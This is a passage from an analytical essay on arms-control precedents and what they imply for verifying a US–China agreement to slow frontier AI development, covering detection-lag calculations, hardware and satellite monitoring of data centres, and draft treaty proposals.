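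In late September there was still no replacement. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman warning that negotiations would be long and meticulous. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November that they needed to reduce nuclear risks. *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (RIA Novosti, 2026) reports that the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible. Neither statement limits any weapons. The lapse is too recent to show how far either country will build up, because new missiles and submarines take years to make.

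### Why competition moves and limits fail

In most of these cases, competition moved to whatever the agreement left out. Navies built cruisers and carriers, the superpowers added warheads, and Russia developed weapons that New START did not cover. This was partly deliberate, since governments are more willing to sign a limit if it leaves them a way to keep competing.

A cap on the most dangerous activity is still valuable if it displaces competition to something safer. But a limit can also speed up progress in the activity it pushes rivals towards. The U.S. Naval Institute article credits treaty and budget limits with making American admirals more innovative, and so better prepared for the Pacific war. A cap on the computing power used in AI training runs would similarly push developers to find more efficient algorithms, which would gradually make the cap less effective.

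Agreements also fail when one party expects, rightly or wrongly, to gain more by withdrawing or cheating. Japan's admirals hoped to gain from open withdrawal in 1934, while the Soviet Union cheated secretly through its biological programme. Hamaguchi and the admirals who defeated his policy disagreed about what Japan could gain from a race, so Japan's view of the treaty depended on who was in charge.

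A third country can also change how useful a limit is to the countries that agreed to it. New START set equal limits on the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, but the United States now worries about deterring Russia and China together. An AI agreement between the United States and China could have the same problem if another country, or companies outside the agreement, began to catch up.

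### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspections could in principle prevent secret cheating and let governments limit things that satellites cannot see, but governments seldom agree to them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because a workable deal has to meet two requirements that often conflict. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or gain a military advantage.

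Their model makes the conflict precise. Suppose a state that has promised not to arm can secretly try to anyway, at a cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and if it fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. If the attempt succeeds or the other side detects it, the deal collapses, and the cheater loses at most *S*, which is everything the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. If the attempt succeeds, the cheater also gains *G* from its new weapons. Leaving out the discount for delay, the deal can hold only if

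[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

In an invented example where *S* is 1, *λ* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.05, the chance of detection must be at least 17% if *G* is 3, 50% if *G* is 6 and 83% if *G* is 9. Suppose that any inspections good enough to detect more than 60% of attempts would also show the inspectors how to attack successfully. A deal is then possible when *G* is 3 or 6, but not when it is 9. As the gain from cheating grows, a state has to reveal more, and eventually it would have to reveal too much to be safe.

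Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms rivalries that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships but never armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could see them under construction. Aircraft were much harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections for any limits on air or land forces, but Britain refused because its officials feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies their forces had.

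By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so Saddam had good reason to fear that even honest inspections would help his enemies kill him. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

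The superpowers sometimes found ways to verify arms limits without exposing too much about their other weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections at their own factories either. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors lasting access to one production site in each country. The Americans devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving the Soviet site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

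Coe and Vaynman show convincingly that officials worried about this trade-off, but less convincingly that it explains most failures. It does not easily explain New START, which lapsed even though the United States and Russia had already carried out inspections that both considered safe. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, considers why adversaries choose to negotiate at all, a question no inspection method can settle.

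The trade-off could be severe for AI. An inspector who checks that a data centre is not training a forbidden model might also learn how the permitted models work, or where the site is vulnerable to sabotage. The problem would be worse in a standoff like MAIM, where each side is already planning sabotage. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they are not large objects that look different from civilian ones. Data centres are large and visible, like warships, but the same chips can run a hospital's software or a military research programme. Limits on AI may depend heavily on whether technical methods can prove compliance without exposing such secrets.

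Their model also implies that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power much less. For AI, this favours partial limits over complete bans, provided that a small violation stays small. But the model also implies that a broader ban can be easier to check. If the powers of the 1920s had banned all motor vehicles, nobody would have had to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones, but their economies would have lost the benefits of vehicles. A halt to all large AI training would likewise be easier to check, but would give up the economic benefits of that training.

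### Whether AI is like nuclear weapons

Missile caps were easier to accept than a cap on AI would be, because extra warheads soon add little, while a lead in AI may keep growing. Pentagon analysts estimated in the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy about 77%. If the benefits of more AI capability don't level off in this way, a small violation of a cap could lead to a large advantage.

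A defender of the comparison can reply that negotiators in 1972 did not feel safe either. They feared breakthroughs, above all a missile defence good enough to make the other side's arsenal useless, and they meant the ABM Treaty to prevent one. In an agreed statement attached to the treaty, the two governments also promised to discuss limits on any future defences based on "other physical principles", which would have included lasers. The naval powers had likewise agreed in 1922 to hold a conference after eight years to consider new technology.

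This reply is partly right, but the diminishing value of extra warheads is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, since both countries went on to build thousands more. Governments that feared a technological surprise still signed limits and kept them for years.

But in 1972 the two sides faced two breakthroughs, missile defence and missiles that carried several warheads, and they limited only the first. Neither side had a missile defence that worked well. The United States led in multiple warheads and kept them out of the agreement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration wanted the ABM Treaty for several reasons, including advantage over the Soviet Union as well as stability. The precedent therefore suggests that rivals can give up a breakthrough when neither expects to benefit much from it. An American government that believed it was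 about to automate AI research would be in a position more like the one it held on multiple warheads.

Another difference is that AI negotiators may have less time. A nationwide missile defence would have needed huge radars that took years to build, so the other side would have had plenty of warning and could have responded with more warheads. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, and AI negotiations at that pace might end long after the danger they were meant to prevent. These precedents are a much better guide if AI progress is gradual than if AI speeds up its own development.

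### How famous treaties mislead

Lessons from arms control usually come from signed treaties, which leaves out most of the failures. Suppose rivals discuss 20 possible limits, sign 4, and keep 3 of those for at least fifteen years. The success rate among signed treaties would be 75%, but only 15% of the attempts would have produced a lasting limit. Governments are also most likely to agree to limit weapons they do not badly want, so the surviving treaties may partly reflect what states would have done anyway.

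Most verified arms control agreements have covered nuclear weapons, so the lessons of arms control come mostly from that field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen verified nuclear agreements since the Second World War, but only two major ones in other fields, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Governments have since abandoned the agreement on conventional forces.

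Critics of arms control also choose their cases selectively. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that a century of agreements has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage, and Krepon observes that the case against nuclear arms control relies heavily on the naval treaties. Those treaties came before a world war, but this does not mean they caused it. Coe and Vaynman reduce the selection bias by studying failed negotiations as well as successful ones. One of the failed negotiations they study, over a missile freeze proposed in 1964, involved terms that closely resembled SALT I but came before satellites were good enough to verify compliance.

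Perhaps the most relevant failure is the United States' 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and objected to the inspections, and the talks failed. This is the closest that rivals have come to negotiating over a weapon that one side had and the other was racing to build. If AI became decisive, the leader and its nearest rival would be in the same position.

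## What a partial AI agreement needs in order to last

A government that accepts a limit on AI needs to know how far a rival could get by cheating before anyone stopped it. Suppose the cheater advances at *r* times the permitted speed for *L* months, where *L* is the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and the moment others find it and respond. Everyone else makes *L* months of permitted progress in that time and the cheater makes *rL*, so it gains

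(*r* − 1)*L*

months of permitted progress. The deal is safe while this is less than *D*, the lead that would be decisive, measured in the same units.

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. If *r* is 3, *L* is 2 and *D* is 6, the cheater gains 4 months and the deal holds. If *r* is 5, the cheater gains 8 months and the deal fails. Cutting the lag to one month reduces the gain to 4 months, and the deal holds again.

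The lag includes both the time it takes to discover a violation and the time it takes to respond. Inspectors who find a violation within a week achieve little if governments then spend half a year arguing about whether it happened.

The calculation also assumes that the two sides start level. If one is already three months ahead and gains four more by cheating, its lead grows to seven months, more than *D*. If the side behind gained four months the same way, it would be only one month ahead. An equal limit therefore protects the leader better than the follower, so the follower has more reason to insist on strict inspections.

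### Cheating that speeds itself up

A cheater that let AI improve itself would probably get faster during the violation. If *r* starts at *r*₀ and doubles every *T* months, the gain becomes

(*r*₀*T* / ln 2) × (2^(*L*/*T*) − 1) − *L*.

The table gives the gain, in months of permitted progress, for a cheater that starts at three times the permitted speed.

| Detection lag | *r* stays at 3 | *r* doubles every 6 months | *r* doubles every 2 months | *r* doubles every month |
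|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 months | 4 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 11 |
| 3 months | 6 | 7.8 | 13 | 27 |
| 4 months | 8 | 11 | 22 | 61 |

If *D* is 6, the other parties have three months to stop a cheater whose speed is constant, but only about six weeks if its speed doubles every month. Self-improvement adds little in the first month but a great deal by the fourth, so a deal with monthly inspections might survive a feedback loop that would ruin one with yearly inspections.

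### What inspectors could check in 2026

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared AI work follows the rules, and that the country is doing no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres. The paper considers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

States could check compliance with a partial AI agreement in six largely independent ways. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying, need little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the equipment until engineers have done much more work on it.

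*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. For example, a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's calculations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

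Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments can often use physical inspections of data centres instead of waiting for better equipment. Inspections would be intrusive, and inspectors might learn secrets, which is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. To reduce this problem, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for checking that a known cluster ran no undeclared work, even if the two sides trust none of the same processors.

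Large data centres are the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect those using more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the high-bandwidth memory. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

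### What is harder to see

Smaller data centres look like ordinary buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s uses much the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that used satellite images to recognise every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

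The chips for such a site may already be missing from the records. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion are now in Chinese hands despite export controls. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 320,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal chips hidden on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site big enough to train a frontier model.

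Better algorithms make all this harder every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10,000 H100s today, just enough to detect by satellite, would take about 1,100 in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two ordinary years of research.

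Inspectors would have great difficulty monitoring AI research, because much of it needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers made about half of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

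Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people now have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them. The United States already rewards people who report financial crimes with 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Similar rewards, with asylum for the whistleblower's family, might persuade someone to expose a secret laboratory.

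This becomes less promising as AI takes over the research. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could expose it. Copies of an AI researcher are also easy to make and hard to find. But inspectors could read everything an AI wrote at a monitored data centre, a level of monitoring few people would accept for human scientists.

### How four kinds of limit compare

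Each kind of limit leaves a cheater with something different to gain and gives outsiders something different to look for.

| Limit | What a cheater gains | What others must detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on particular uses | Usually no lead in AI development | The forbidden use | The race continues at full speed |
| Cap on new data-centre capacity | More computing power | Construction of large sites | Better algorithms still raise capabilities |
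| Wait before new models do AI research | Faster research | Activity inside a company | Nothing is visible from outside |
| Near-complete halt | Any progress it makes | Small clusters and forbidden research | Even a slow secret project can pull ahead |

A ban on particular uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, easily passes the detection-lag test. Breaking the ban rarely speeds up AI development, so *r* stays close to 1. For the same reason, the ban does not prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead.

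In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres they build. He argues that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding huge amounts of computing power, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. To verify the limit, he would copy the system that checks civilian nuclear programmes. Countries would declare their large data centres, an international body would keep accounts of chips and memory, and inspectors would make routine and short-notice visits.

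Violations of Wenger's cap would be very easy to detect. A gigawatt site is about a hundred times larger than the smallest ones that satellites reliably find, and others could see it being built long before its chips were running. But the cap would not restrict research in existing data centres. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, developers could train much more capable models without adding chips.

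A limit measured in gigawatts would also favour the United States, because the best Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Wenger would let other countries build more to serve their own populations. That might attract them to the deal, but it could help a third country catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest developer reached the frontier.

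A waiting period before companies can use a new model for AI research acts directly on the feedback loop, but satellite images cannot show whether a company obeys it. How much a cheater would gain depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability would otherwise double every year, a 75-day wait slows it only slightly, and *r* is about 1.1 for a company that ignores the rule. If capability would otherwise double every month, *r* is about 2.2. With *D* at 6, the deal could then tolerate a lag of up to five months, though *D* would probably be smaller if AI were improving that quickly. To detect violations, governments would need evaluators inside the companies with access to records of how researchers use each model. Anthropic's 14-day wait could give evaluators some practice at this.

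Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and nearly every other country would join. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid new training runs of that size. People could keep using existing models.

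The treaty would also ban research that advances general AI capabilities and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. That limit alone would have allowed about half of the algorithmic advances in the study Scher cites, which is why the treaty needs the research ban. If a country broke the rules, others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could eventually disrupt its AI projects by other means.

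Counting in months of full-speed progress makes it easier to compare a halt with a milder limit, because both *r* and *D* change with the speed that a deal permits. If a secret project runs at a fraction *h* of full speed while everyone else runs at the permitted fraction *s*, it gains (*h* − *s*)*L* months on them by going undetected for *L* months. A secret project running at 30% of full speed would fall behind companies that obey a half-speed limit, but under a halt it would gain 7.2 months if nobody found it for two years. A halt therefore requires inspectors to find much smaller projects than a half-speed limit does.

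This advantage of partial limits disappears if a cheater can use its secret discoveries in its legal projects. Scher recommends reviewing the training code at monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods, which would make this harder.

Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They also warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, limits on training would not be enough and governments would have to control how people used existing models. That point now seems much closer, since agents complete nearly half of the shorter research tasks that OpenAI gives them.

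### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed proposal for an international slowdown. In its Plan A scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. The project recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, calls it the least bad plan he knows of, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

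Plan A is a partial agreement because companies in several countries would keep developing AI, slowly and under verification. The economy would still change enormously, and output could double every year. Lifland considers both Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty worth negotiating for, but Plan A would make AI research public so that no company could hide a dangerous breakthrough, while the treaty would ban the research most likely to produce one.

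Publishing research means a cheater gains less from knowing things its rivals don't, but it also gives better algorithms to everyone outside the deal. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate for ten years, a capability that takes a million H100s today would take about 17 H100s. A slowdown would presumably slow that improvement, but it would have to slow it a great deal for inspectors to remain useful until 2040.

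Plan A also addresses how to respond to cheating, by placing each side's newest computers on territory that the other could reach. A country that broke the agreement would risk losing the machines it needed to exploit the violation, and the response could be almost immediate. But either side could also wreck the other's best computers in a surprise attack, so the arrangement would depend on mutual threats, much as MAIM does.

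### Second place and the price of a deal

China may refuse to sign even a deal that passes the detection-lag test. An equal slowdown would preserve the American lead, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject permanent second place, much as Japan did when it left the naval treaties.

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States threaten restrictions that would hold back Chinese AI. China could avoid them by accepting a mutual slowdown. Second place under a deal would look better to China if the alternative were falling further behind. The threat might also reassure Americans such as Treasury Secretary Bessent, who, according to the Center for American Progress, said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

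The plan depends on Washington being willing to carry out the threat, and recently it has often held back. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was avoiding new export controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting a trade truce. Controls have tightened since then, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still describes a middle path between bargaining and strict enforcement as more likely than either.

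China can also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China has become less dependent on the American market and has withheld shipments of critical minerals and magnets to put pressure on Washington. Its low orders for Nvidia's H200 suggest that it is prepared to do without some American chips, which weakens a threat to withhold them.

The threat could also damage the trust that a deal needs. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who already see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. The Center for American Progress describes a post from China's state broadcaster that sets two conditions for AI talks: Washington must distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition, and it must show that any rules bind its own companies equally.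 A threat to hold back Chinese AI in general would fail the first condition. It would also turn existential risks into bargaining chips, which Thorbecke says must not happen.

Throttling chip sales seems more useful for getting China to negotiate than for punishing it later. Refusing to sell new chips does not disable the ones a country already has, so a cheater that needed only a few more months could finish before the restrictions slowed it down. Pressure also does not resolve China's original complaint about being second. The United States could instead let China advance faster until the gap had closed, or give Chinese inspectors more access than it received in return. Either would be a real concession, but a government that feels cheated by a deal will probably leave it as soon as it can.

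### Whether partial deals grow stronger or fall apart

People who favour starting small expect each agreement to make the next one easier. The Center for American Progress wants the US and China to agree on a narrow definition of a security threat and expand it over time. Scher and colleagues, who want a near-total halt to AI development, propose starting with confidence-building and transparency before working up to their full treaty. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

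An early deal could shorten the detection lag, because inspectors would learn which sites exist and what normal activity looks like, and so notice changes sooner. In the detection-lag test with *r* at 3, cutting the lag from three months to one means the parties are safe as long as a decisive lead is more than two months, instead of six. Engineers could also test their equipment in real data centres before anyone relies on it for a stricter limit.

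Pessimists expect the opposite. A modest deal could let leaders claim to have dealt with the problem while research continues where the deal does not apply. The deal could also become unsafe without any cheating. Suppose the parties sign when *r* is 3, *L* is 2 and *D* is 6. Two years later, AI is improving so quickly that a three-month lead would be decisive, so the same four-month gain is now too large. Each government would then have reason to leave before the other. Evidence of cheating would probably be ambiguous, and officials might have only weeks to decide whether a surge in power use was an accounting error or a secret project.

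A right to inspect may not help if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Governments may fear offending a rival or being wrong in public, and those fears would lengthen the lag in an AI agreement too.

The optimistic prediction is more convincing for deals that put inspectors into data centres than for deals that consist of promises. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and its members were no better able to catch the Soviet programme in 1990 than in 1975. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 also do not let either side check anything. Wenger's cap restrains AI less directly than a waiting period would, but it might be the better first step, since it would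 give both countries a reason to count chips and visit each other's largest sites.

A deal that later collapsed could still have been worthwhile. If neither side had cheated much, they would resume racing with roughly the same gap between them as before, and both would have had extra time for safety research. The collapse would be more dangerous if one government had stopped watching its rival because of the deal.

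Time is the main obstacle to building up an agreement gradually. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972 but did not accept permanent inspectors at each other's missile factories until 1987. If AI negotiators also took fifteen years, and algorithms kept improving at their historical rate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall about 14-million-fold in that time. Negotiators would have to get inspectors into the largest data centres within a year or two, while those sites still matter most.
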